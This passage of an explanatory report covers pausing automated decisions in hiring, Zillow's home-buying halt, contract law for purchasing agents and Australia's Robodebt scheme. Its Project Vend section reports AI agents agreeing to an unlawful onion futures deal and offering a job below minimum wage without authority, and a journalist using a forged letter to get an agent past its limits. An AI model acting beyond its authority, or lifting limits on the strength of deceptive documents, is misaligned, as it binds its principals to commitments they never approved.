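Suppose the insurer's scoring ran for 12 weeks with pass rates of 30% for group A and 21% for group B. It rejected 840 people from group A and 948 from group B. About 108 of those in group B would have passed at a 30% rate, but the totals don't show which ones. Rereading all 1,788 rejected applications would take about 300 hours.

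The insurer should begin its review with applicants for jobs that are still open, since they can still get an interview, and then take people whose scores fell just below the cut-off. Limiting the review to group B would save time, but treating applicants differently by race, sex or age could be unlawful in itself, so it is safer to review everyone the faulty scoring could have affected.

The reviewers shouldn't see the original score or know which applications the software rejected. The insurer can mix in some that passed, so that the reviewers don't assume every application is weak. If someone else already has the job, dismissing that person would also be unfair. The insurer can instead offer the wrongly rejected applicant an interview for the next similar vacancy, and ask its lawyers whether it owes her anything more.

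As at the lender, this review depends on good records. The age discrimination claim against Workday shows how much work it takes to reconstruct them later. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) sets out a three-stage plan. Applicants first list every employer they applied to through Workday. An outside administrator then compares those names with Workday's list of employers that enabled its AI features. Finally, the lawyers ask the matching employers whether the AI recommended each applicant.

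Even the list of employers is open to dispute, because an employer may have turned a feature on without ever receiving a score from it. Lin said that Workday could leave such customers out if it could "determine definitively" that they had received no scores, according to Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025). A log of when a feature was on therefore can't replace a record of what it did to each application.

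### What applicants can demand in New York City and California

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgment in hiring and promotion. Before an employer uses one, an independent auditor must have checked it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. At least ten business days beforehand, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. An applicant can ask in writing what kind of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them.

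The notice must explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation, but the city's rules don't require the employer to provide another process. An employer can therefore refuse an applicant's request for a human reader. The audit compares pass rates by sex, race and ethnicity but not by age, the ground on which 15,000 people have joined the case against Workday. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' pass rates, so an employer could publish an audit showing a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

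Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. The city's enforcement department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. A state comptroller's audit published in December 2025 found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

California has two sets of rules. The first, from the state's Civil Rights Council, took effect on 1 October 2025 and confirms that existing discrimination law covers automated decisions in employment. Employers must keep the related records, including data from the automated system, for at least four years, as *A Stop Button Enters the HR AI Budget Meeting* notes. An applicant who suspects discrimination can complain to the Civil Rights Department, and a disabled applicant can ask for a reasonable accommodation, such as a different form of test.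 These rules don't entitle every applicant to a decision by a person, but the records allow a later review.

The second set of rules comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency, and businesses must comply with its provisions on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers larger businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions, including hiring. They must tell applicants before using it, explain on request how it reached a result, and in principle let people opt out. If an applicant opts out before the screening starts, the employer may not run the software on her application. If she opts out later, the employer has up to 15 business days to stop. A rejection could arrive before then, as Mobley says he received one of his within an hour.

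An applicant who opts out stops automated screening of her own application, but employers don't have to offer an opt-out in two cases. The first is when applicants can appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to change the decision. The second is when the hiring tool only assesses how well someone could do the job, works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The employer is the first to judge whether the tool meets those conditions, and an applicant who doubts that judgment has little evidence of her own until she sees how the tool treated other people.

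Neither the city nor the state gives an applicant a way to halt the screening of everyone else. The rights they give applicants also don't require an employer to suspend a tool that appears biased, which the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

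## Contracts: halting new commitments while old ones are honoured

An employer that pauses its screening can still accept or reject any applicant in the queue, because it has no contract with them. But a company that pauses purchasing cannot cancel the rights of a homeowner who has signed a sale contract or a supplier whose offer it has accepted. It therefore has to separate the commitments it can still avoid from those it must keep or pay to get out of. In October 2021 the US property website Zillow did this according to whether a contract to buy the home had been signed.

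### How Zillow stopped buying homes

In 2018 Zillow started Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, renovated them and put them up for sale. Its pricing software was not an AI agent, and people helped to set the prices. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), an order by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises the claims of investors who sued Zillow. They say that Zillow Offers originally combined an algorithm's price with the judgment of specialist analysts. They allege that Zillow, which was buying fewer homes than its competitors, responded with "Project Ketchup", in which purchasing managers raised the algorithm's prices by up to 7%, or $28,000 on a $400,000 home. The order allowed the investors to sue as a group but didn't decide whether their allegations are true.

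Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. On 17 October a spokesperson said the business was "beyond operational capacity" and was not taking on any more contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zillow takes a break from flipping houses* (2021). The next day Zillow (2021) announced it would sign no new contracts to buy homes until the end of the year.

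The pause covered only that step. Zillow kept buying homes whose owners had already signed, and kept renovating and selling the homes it owned. It referred owners who hadn't signed to a local estate agent in its Premier Agent programme, which gave them another way to sell and earned Zillow money. Signing was a convenient cutoff because US states generally enforce a contract for the sale of land only against someone who has signed it.

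Zillow didn't say who had ordered the pause, although its chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, explained it in the announcement. On the morning of 2 November, before the pause was due to end, the board decided to close the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), and Zillow said it would cut about a quarter of its workforce.

### A pricing error and a shortage of builders

In October Zillow blamed a backlog in renovations and closings, caused by shortages of labour and supplies. In November its main reason was that home prices had proved far harder to forecast than it had expected (Zillow, 2021). A company would need different evidence before restarting after each of these faults.

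Zillow (2021) explained the pricing error on its November earnings call. The business depended on forecasting home sale prices three to six months ahead. Zillow had aimed to keep its average result within 2% of breaking even, which is $8,000 either way on a $400,000 home. In the second quarter it made 5.76%, or about $23,000 on such a home, and for the fourth quarter it expected to lose between 5% and 7%. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, said the forecasts had lagged behind rapidly rising prices early in the year. Zillow then bought faster, and prices began to rise more slowly. In the third quarter it wrote down its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

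The shortage of capacity mainly delayed sales. Parker admitted that Zillow had overestimated how quickly it could expand, and the home-buying division's revenue came to $1.2 billion instead of about $1.45 billion. Delay also made the pricing error more expensive, because Zillow bore the risk of price changes for longer while homes waited for builders.

A national shortage of builders can't be the whole explanation. RealTrends (2021) reported that competitors said they would carry on, and RISMedia (2021) reported that Opendoor, the market leader, bought 15,181 homes in the same quarter, 79% more than in the previous one. The investors allege that Zillow made its own shortage worse by cutting contractors' pay and the amount of work in each job, which led many contractors to turn the jobs down.

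If builders had been the only problem, a pause until the new year would have been enough, because the backlog would have shrunk with no new homes added, but a pause could not fix a pricing error. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told investors that Zillow could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets. He closed the business because it would be consistently profitable only at a much larger size, where another bad forecast would put too much capital at risk.

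The October pause was still the right first step for both faults. Signing no new contracts prevented further overpayment, even though Zillow had publicly blamed the builders. Blocking all orders at Knight would likewise have worked without a diagnosis.

Zillow's 2% limit could also have served as an earlier trigger. The second-quarter profit was almost three times the upper limit and, like the later losses, came from inaccurate forecasts. A trigger set for large errors in either direction would have prompted a review in July or August, during the quarter in which Zillow bought 9,680 homes. Managers could have held purchases steady while someone checked the forecasts, even though few would halt a business over high profits. Zillow instead expanded, which Parker attributed to its good first quarter.

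### What it cost to honour the signed contracts

The pause did not prevent losses on homes already under contract. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy by the end of September but didn't yet own. Business of Home reported that homes usually close 7 to 90 days after signing, so a contract signed just before the pause could have closed as late as mid-January.

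The outcome was better than Zillow had feared. Zillow (2022) reported write-downs of only $93 million in its fourth-quarter shareholder letter, because homes were selling for more than it had expected. It sold 8,353 homes instead of the planned 5,000 but still held about 10,000 at the end of the year, so it must have bought roughly as many as it sold. It lost an average of $24,738 before interest on each home sold that quarter. The home-buying division lost $881 million before tax in 2021, although that figure includes both the ordinary costs of running the business and the effects of the two faults.

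Breaking the contracts might not have saved much. Under US state law, a buyer who walks away from a home purchase generally owes the seller the difference between the contract price and the home's market value, which is close to the overpayment the buyer is trying to avoid. Many home contracts cap this amount at the buyer's deposit, which makes walking away cheaper. But the seller may already have committed to another house, and a company that abandons thousands of sellers will have trouble finding new ones.

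The investors' lawsuit also relies on the reason Zillow gave in October. They claim that Zillow had misled them about its pricing and that the October announcement was the first of several partial corrections. In September 2025 an appeals court upheld their right to sue as a group, according to Real Estate News (2026). On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026). The foundation, which supported Zillow's appeal, objects that the decision lets an announcement count as a correction without correcting the earlier statement. Whoever is right, a company that stops before it knows the cause is safer announcing what it has stopped and saying that it is still investigating.

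### Agents that make promises

Zillow's software estimated prices, but newer agents also negotiate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, tested one in its offices with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI. The agent, Claudius, ran a small shop, looking for suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the experiment.

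Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. Other limits were only written instructions. In the first phase, Anthropic told Claudius that the shop would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and that it shouldn't order far more than the roughly 30 units of each product that fitted in storage. An AI model can misread or ignore such instructions, but it can't spend money without access to a payment system.

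In the second phase, Anthropic added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive and required it to approve all financial decisions. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so Seymour was a poor substitute for a human approver.

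The payment block also didn't stop the agents from making promises. When an employee proposed buying onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Seymour drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and a colleague had to tell it that it had no authority to employ anyone. The shop had paid nothing in either case, but a contract can form before anyone pays.

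In both cases a colleague happened to read the conversation and the agent accepted the correction. It would be unwise to rely on such persuasion to stop an agent. Office colleagues are also more forgiving than a supplier holding a large stock of onions. The project's overseers had stronger control, which they used after Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive.

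Outsiders may use deception to get a limit lifted. In a test of Vendo, a purchasing agent from Andon Labs, about 25 journalists at Fortune (2026) asked it for firearms, edible insects and marijuana, and it refused them all. One of them used Claude to produce a fake letter on hotel letterhead. An e-mail or letter, however official it looks, shouldn't be enough for a company to let its agent resume buying. The instruction should come through a system that outsiders can't write to.

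### Five states of a deal

A US furniture maker uses an agent to buy chair frames, typically 1,000 at a time for $40 each. At 10:00 on Monday, one of its buyers discovers that the agent has been using the wrong sales forecast and orders an internal stop, which keeps the agent from sending, accepting or changing anything. The effect on each deal depends on how far it has gone.

| State of the deal | What the internal stop achieves | What it can't do |
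|---|---|---|
| Draft: the offer is ready but unsent | Keeps the offer inside the company, if the stop also covers the mail queue | Replace an order that the factory really needs |
| Offer sent | Keeps the agent from raising or repeating the offer | Prevent the supplier from accepting |
| Accepted | Keeps the agent from enlarging the order | Cancel the contract |
| Partly performed: 400 frames delivered | Keeps the agent from ordering extra frames | Excuse payment for the 400, or release the company from taking the other 600 |
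| Completed | Nothing for this deal | Reverse it, which would take a compensating action such as an agreed return |

An offer that the agent has already sent is the most urgent case, because switching off the agent doesn't withdraw it. In US contract law, an offer generally stands until it expires, the other side rejects it or a withdrawal reaches them. Suppose a furniture maker's agent has offered to buy 1,000 frames. If the supplier accepts at 10:15 and the withdrawal arrives at 10:40, the company has bought the frames. An acceptance sent by post usually takes effect when it is posted, so a withdrawal can be too late even before the company hears from the supplier. A supplier may also accept an ordinary purchase order by promptly shipping the goods.

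Some offers can't be withdrawn for a time. Under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which governs sales of goods in every state except Louisiana, a merchant who promises in a signed writing to keep an offer open must do so for the stated period, up to three months, even if the other side paid nothing for the promise. An agent's e-mail can qualify as a signed writing, so a sentence such as "we will hold this offer for 30 days" could bind the furniture maker. The company should block its agent from making such promises without approval.

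Short expiry dates limit how many offers are still open when the agent is stopped. If it sends 30 offers a day and each stands for 14 days, up to 420 could be open. A two-day limit would reduce that to at most 60, few enough for employees to withdraw in a morning. Employees also need a list of the open offers that they can read while the agent is off.

Once the supplier has accepted, the furniture maker can perform the contract, negotiate a cancellation, or break the contract and pay damages. Suppose the frames would now sell for only $36 each, $4 below the contract price. A supplier left with all 1,000 could usually claim $4,000 plus its extra costs. The furniture maker would lose the same $4,000 if it took the frames and resold them, and less if it could use them later.

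A mistake by the agent doesn't normally cancel the contract, but courts are more willing to undo it if the other side knew or should have known of the mistake. Under US law, the manufacturer whose agent agreed to pay €55 for a pump when the supplier had asked for €52 would have a good argument, because the supplier knew its own price. The furniture maker has a weaker argument, because its supplier couldn't see the sales forecast.

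If the supplier has reasonable grounds to doubt that the furniture maker will perform, the UCC lets it demand assurance in writing. A buyer that fails to give adequate assurance within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, repudiates the contract. If the demand goes to an inbox that only the stopped agent reads, it may go unanswered, and the furniture maker could break a contract it intended to keep.

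Once the company has received and kept 400 frames, it owes $16,000 for them. If the finance department responded to the fault by freezing every payment the agent set up, it would stop the bad payments but also leave that debt unpaid. Calling the supplier promptly may help with the other 600 frames, because the supplier has more reason to agree to a smaller order if it hasn't yet cut the metal.

Completed deals still need attention. Under the UCC, a buyer who finds a defect must tell the seller within a reasonable time or lose its remedies. If the agent also inspected delivery records and reported defects, an employee has to take over that work immediately, even though the stop was meant to halt purchasing.

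### When suppliers may rely on the agent

Most of these rules assume that the agent could bind the company in the first place. Whether a human buyer can do so often depends on apparent authority. A company is bound by what an employee agrees to if its own conduct gave the other side reason to believe the employee had the power to agree. Even after the company ends the employee's authority internally, the other side may keep relying on that authority until it has notice or some other reason for doubt.

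Software isn't a person, so US law doesn't treat an AI agent as an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, gives suppliers similar protection. If the parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct, their "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed it. A federal statute, the E-SIGN Act, has a related rule that also applies in New York. UETA dates from 1999 and wasn't written with software that negotiates in free text in mind, but its definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to include it.

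The furniture maker therefore can't refuse an order merely because no employee saw it. Suppose its agent has ordered frames from one supplier every week for a year. On Monday the company sets the agent's internal spending limit to zero, but a forgotten second copy of the agent orders 500 frames on Tuesday. The supplier can't know about the new limit and ships them. The company would probably have to pay $20,000. It would have had a much better defence if it had told the supplier on Monday that the agent could no longer place orders. Compound doesn't depend on this kind of notice, because a closed market there refuses new loans to everyone, whether or not they have heard of the closure.

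The company can avoid much of this by deciding in advance which step binds it. Its agreements with suppliers, and every message the agent sends, could state that the agent only makes proposals and that an order binds the company only when a named employee issues it. Stopping at that step would then prevent every new commitment, as Zillow's refusal to sign did. The company has to follow its own rule, though, because if it regularly pays for orders that no employee issued, a supplier can argue that the company has given up the requirement.

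### Notices to send with the stop

Zillow's website told visitors that it was no longer making offers on homes and could connect them with an estate agent, and it directed customers with a contract to their accounts, as Swanson, in *Zillow Offers Shuts Down*, reported. A public notice like this can end an offer that a company made to the public in the same way. It doesn't reliably withdraw an offer to a particular supplier, who may never visit the page. The furniture maker needs to send individual messages:

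- Every supplier with an open offer gets a withdrawal that identifies the offer by number and date. Where the company has promised to keep an offer open, it asks the supplier to release it.
- Regular suppliers learn that, from a stated time, messages from the agent no longer commit the company, and which employee can place orders instead.
- Suppliers with accepted or partly performed orders get confirmation that those orders stand, with the name of a person who will answer questions and handle deliveries.
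- Suppliers still negotiating learn that talks have paused and when they can expect to hear more, so that they can offer their stock elsewhere.

The furniture maker should send the withdrawals first, because any delay gives a supplier more time to accept. Under UETA, an e-mail counts as received once it reaches the system the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody has opened it, so the furniture maker should use the address from the negotiation and keep a record of delivery. Its second message also has to be distinct from the third, because a supplier that reads only "our purchasing system has been suspended" might conclude that its existing order is in doubt, stop production and demand assurance.

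### Dividing authority between purchasing, legal and finance

Any duty buyer in purchasing, like the lender's duty managers, should be able to order a short hold, here on new offers and acceptances. Buyers know which suppliers are waiting and which parts the factory will run out of first, and they can place an urgent order by hand.

The legal department should write the notices in advance so that buyers can send a standard withdrawal on a Saturday without waiting for a lawyer. A lawyer should approve any message telling a supplier that the company won't take goods it has ordered before it is sent, because that message can itself break the contract.

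Finance should decide whether to perform accepted contracts or pay to cancel them, after asking purchasing what the factory can use. The board should decide on contracts large enough to threaten the company, as Zillow's board did when it closed Zillow Offers.

Finance should also have the authority to restart the agent, and should do so only after someone outside purchasing has compared the agent's recent forecasts and prices with actual results. Buyers with volume targets have the same conflict of interest as a head of lending with sales targets. If the investors' account of Project Ketchup is right, Zillow's purchasing managers let this conflict influence their decisions.

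## Collections: the Australian Robodebt scheme and the stop that came late

Unlike Zillow, which stopped buying homes before it knew exactly what had gone wrong, the Australian government ran its automated debt scheme for more than four years, even though it had legal advice casting doubt on the scheme before it began. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme, known as Robodebt, claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 current and former benefit recipients without a proper legal basis. These figures come from Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, who approved the first settlement of a class action over the scheme.

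Robodebt was rule-based automation, not AI. Its software applied one formula to everyone and sent letters based on the result. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran it through Centrelink, which pays benefits, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for benefits policy.

### How averaging created false debts

A recipient's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, which she reported to Centrelink. The tax office recorded her total wages for a longer period, often the whole year. The scheme divided that total equally among the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what she had reported.

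Suppose a shop assistant earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, A$13,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. If the tax office has only her annual total, averaging assigns A$500 to each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. If each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100 reduces the benefit by 50 cents (a simplified version of the real rules), the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight and a debt of A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

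The errors don't cancel out over the year. Averaging also understates her wages in the first half, but she received no benefits then, so nothing offsets the false debt.

The software first sent the recipient a letter asking her to confirm or update her income by a set date. If she didn't reply, or couldn't produce enough payslips or bank statements, it treated the average as her real income and sent a debt notice. Some of the debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people needed payslips from jobs they had left long before. Under AWS's guidance on approval gates, a lack of response normally blocks the action, but under Robodebt it led to a debt notice.

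The government could then deduct money from the person's later benefits, take her tax refund or recover money from her bank account. It also used private debt collectors.

### The chances to stop

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Justice Beach (2026) quoted its findings at length when he approved a second settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The inquiry also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them and none by the other four, who included the former minister Scott Morrison.

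| Date | Chance to stop | Who knew | Who could stop the scheme | Why it went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 to March 2015 | DSS lawyers and policy staff warned that averaging might not fit the law | Both departments and Morrison, then social services minister | Morrison, or the Cabinet committee that approved the scheme | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and said the law needn't change |
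| Late 2016 to January 2017 | Recipients complained in large numbers, and DHS paused the scheme | The public, both departments and Alan Tudge, the human services minister | DHS and Tudge | DHS worked on recipients' experience of the scheme but kept averaging |
| January to April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated | DSS knew of the 2014 legal advice | DHS and Tudge, since the Ombudsman could only make recommendations | A DSS official misled the Ombudsman, who found that the scheme followed the law |
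| Up to May 2017 | A tribunal rejected averaging in about 29 cases | DHS, whose decisions the tribunal was reviewing | DHS and Tudge, since the tribunal could rule only on the debt before it | The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed to a court |
| 2018 | A private law firm gave DSS advice that cast doubt on the scheme | DSS | Both departments and their ministers | The departments kept the scheme running despite the advice |
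| 2019 | Two recipients brought test cases, and in September the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging broke the law | DHS's secretary Renée Leon, her lawyers and, at a disputed date, the minister Stuart Robert | Leon and Robert | DHS sought the Solicitor-General's opinion before stopping, and the halt came about two months after it |
| November 2019 | The government stopped raising debts based solely on averages | The public | The government | The halt didn't cancel existing debts |
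| May 2020 | The government announced refunds | The public | The government | Until then it had argued in court that it could keep money it had collected |

In November 2014 a DSS policy manager called the proposal "flawed" because the law assessed income fortnightly, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In February 2015 Morrison received a briefing which said that DSS thought the law would have to change, but by 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said that no change was needed.

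The inquiry found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice had reversed. If he had asked, he would have learned that the DSS officials who had raised the objection believed DHS had dropped averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the proposal. The government also had a financial reason not to reopen the question, because it expected the package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

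### The pause of January 2017

According to Progress in Political Economy, an independent member of parliament had received more than 100 complaints about the debts by late 2016 and asked the Ombudsman to investigate. DHS paused the scheme once, in January 2017, so it had both the technical means and the authority to stop it. But it used the pause to improve how recipients experienced the scheme, and clearer letters couldn't correct debts calculated from average income instead of actual fortnightly income.

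The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman reported in April that it was consistent with the law. This independent check failed because the Ombudsman depended on the departments for evidence.

Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and didn't mention the 2014 legal advice. The inquiry found that the Ombudsman later received the advice with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal. The departments also withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the explanation was false. The anti-corruption body concluded that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. An outside reviewer therefore needs to be able to obtain the original documents, including the instructions to the lawyers, without relying on a summary from the people who want to restart the system.

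The inquiry thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the start of 2017, when it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. It found that Tudge instead used individual recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of his power.

### Tribunal decisions and the last two years

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases by 30 May 2017. Pro Bono Australia, citing the Guardian, mentions 76 other cases in which the tribunal set debts aside and the government didn't appeal. An appeal within the tribunal would have led to a published ruling that other recipients could use. As Murphy observed, the government could have followed the decisions or, if it disagreed, asked a court to settle it.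 Because it did neither, each successful challenge removed only one debt, and the software kept producing others by the same method.

DHS could have made those losses trigger a pause. For example, once the tribunal had rejected the same method three times, it could have required its lawyers to hold all similar debts until a court ruled on the method. The inquiry's milder recommendation was that Services Australia, DHS's successor, identify tribunal cases with significant legal implications and bring them to senior officials' attention. That would have helped, but in 2018 senior people already had warnings they didn't act on.

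Civil Service World's *Rage against the machine* reports that DSS received the law firm's advice that year, and that DHS had discontinued a 2017 review of the scheme after the review found many flaws. The chief counsel at DHS took no steps to advise executives about the legal risk or the need for an outside opinion. InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023) reports that the inquiry found she knew they didn't want such advice. She was one of the four people the anti-corruption body cleared of corrupt conduct.

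The inquiry rejected Robert's account of how promptly he acted to end the scheme and found that Leon took the first steps, according to a passage quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Leon testified that Robert at first dismissed her calls to end it. Robert maintains that he worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme, the Goulburn Post reports. The inquiry also criticised Leon, finding that she had handled parts of the first test case, brought by a recipient named Masterton, to avoid public scrutiny. In the second test case, *Amato*, the government agreed on 27 November 2019 to a court declaration that the debt was invalid.

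### What the November 2019 halt left in place

The halt applied to new debts based solely on averaged income. If an official had other evidence, such as payslips, DHS could still raise a debt. That exception was reasonable in principle, since some recipients had been overpaid, but the word "solely" could also allow a debt based partly on averaged income.

The halt didn't cancel existing debts. If the shop assistant had received her notice for A$2,600 in October 2019 and paid A$600 before the halt, Centrelink would still have recorded the remaining A$2,000 as a debt, and the government would have kept the A$600. In February 2020 the government accepted in court that averaging alone gave it no legal basis for a debt, but denied that it had to return the money. It argued that some recipients did owe something, even though it had calculated their debts unlawfully.

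On 29 May 2020 Robert announced refunds for debts based wholly or partly on averages, a wider group than the halt had covered. On 1 July the government said it would reduce the debts to zero where people had paid nothing, and refunds began on 27 July. The shop assistant would therefore have waited at least eight months after the halt to get her A$600 back.

A stop on new debts doesn't, by itself, stop collection of old ones. A payment plan can continue, and a tax refund due in December can still go towards a debt raised in October. Murphy lists tax refunds among the government's means of recovery but doesn't say when the government stopped taking them for averaged debts, so it is unclear how much it collected this way after the halt.

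A better stop would have suspended recovery of every averaged debt on the same day, including deductions from benefits, seizure of tax refunds and collection by outside agencies. Centrelink could have kept paying benefits and collecting debts it had checked against fortnightly payslips. It would also have had to tell people they could stop paying, since many would otherwise have kept paying for fear of a penalty.

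### Returning the money

The figures for Robodebt vary widely, mostly because they count different groups.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 433,000 people and A$1.763 billion | People with debts based wholly or partly on averages, and the total claimed from them |
| 381,000 people and A$751 million | Those among them who paid or had money taken, and the amount |
| A$707.9 million | Refunds the government had already made when the parties reached the first settlement |
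| 648,000 people | Everyone in the class action at the first settlement, including about 202,000 whose final debts rested on payslips or similar evidence |
| 394,000 people and A$112 million | People due a share of the first settlement, and its total including legal costs |
| Up to A$548.5 million | The second settlement, which the parties signed in September 2025 and the court approved on 23 June 2026 |
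| 116,000 people | Approximate number registered for the second settlement, according to Beach |

SBS puts the number registered at about 125,000, possibly because the court admitted people who had registered late. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's cost at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the A$1.763 billion in withdrawn debts and the two settlements. If the newspaper added those amounts, its figure includes about A$1 billion that the government claimed but never collected.

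The government made the refunds fairly quickly once it had decided to. It had returned 94% of the A$751 million by November 2020, when the parties reached the first settlement in principle. The government had made the mistake and also held the money, whereas Compound had to ask users to return tokens they had wrongly received. The government also withdrew averaged debts as a group instead of asking each person to prove an error, which would have repeated the original demand for old payslips.

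The first settlement mainly compensated people, with simple interest, for the time they had been without their money. At an illustrative rate of 5%, someone whose A$2,000 the government had held for two years would receive A$200. The settlement paid nothing to the roughly 52,000 people who had received an averaged debt but never paid any of it.

The second settlement came after the inquiry published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen in 2021. It provides up to A$475 million for compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People who repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving a loss. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government took, can receive A$1,000 if they show the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may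 lead to a larger payment but requires evidence.

The two settlements also differ in how people get paid. The first paid eligible people automatically if the government had their bank details. The second required them to register, by 6 March 2026 according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). One objector warned that vulnerable people might not realise they had to register. The government already knew who had repaid an averaged debt, so it could in principle have paid the fixed A$1,750 without registration, though an individual assessment needs the claimant's help.

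The administrator expects to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the halt. Some losses cannot be undone by any compensating action. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and under the second settlement, people close to those who died can claim if they developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result.

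### Evidence, authority or willingness

In 2015 the evidence didn't reach everyone who could act on it. Cabinet approved a proposal that didn't mention averaging, and DSS officials thought their objection had succeeded. Morrison, who had the authority to hold the proposal back, knew enough to question it but didn't.

A lack of evidence is a much weaker explanation after early 2017. The departments had the 2014 advice, the complaints and the tribunal decisions, and DHS had shown that it could pause the scheme. Neither the Ombudsman nor the tribunal had the authority to halt all the debts, but the departments and ministers could do so without anyone's permission, so what they mainly lacked was willingness. Whiteford (2021) also argues that the government ignored evidence of unlawfulness from as early as 2017.

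How much individual officials knew is harder to establish. In 2021, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and leaned towards incompetence as the explanation. Five years later, with the inquiry's documents available, Beach considered the case for deliberate or reckless misconduct stronger, particularly for the period from 2017. Because of the settlement, no court tried that claim.

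The government's reluctance to stop is striking because a pause would have done it little harm. A lender that pauses its agent soon has thousands of applicants waiting for an answer, but nobody is harmed by waiting for a demand to repay money. A 2016 law had also removed the six-year limit on recovering these debts in court, so the government wouldn't have lost valid claims while a court or the Solicitor-General considered averaging. But the savings would have arrived later, and ministers would have had to explain the delay. A public body can reduce that pressure by giving someone who isn't responsible for the savings the authority to pause new debts and recovery while a serious legal question remains open.

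### What the government has changed

The government replied to the inquiry on 13 November 2023 and accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia. The inquiry's own list has 57 because it includes an unnumbered call to repeal the section of the freedom of information law that protects Cabinet documents.

Two recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. The first is that the government consider a consistent legal framework under which people could seek review of automated decisions, departments would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The second is that it consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit such systems. Accepting a recommendation to "consider" a law doesn't commit the government to passing one. Neither recommendation mentions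 a power to suspend a system, so an auditor might find another scheme like Robodebt and still have to persuade the department to stop it.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government had carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how departments respond to the Ombudsman by March 2026. These address the two deceptions the commission found, but they don't set general rules for automated decisions. The commission's list of completed reforms didn't include a new law or monitoring body for such decisions. The EU's AI Act classes AI that public authorities use to reclaim benefits as high-risk, but it probably wouldn't cover a system of fixed rules like Robodebt.

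The recommendation closest to a business-level stop is that Services Australia should not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is reviewing or disputing it, unless a law expressly allows it to. Under this rule, the shop assistant could have halted collection of her A$2,600 by disputing the debt, before any official accepted that averaging was wrong. But the rule would not have protected people who never opened the letter or who assumed the government's figures were right.

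## Collections: stops that a debtor can trigger

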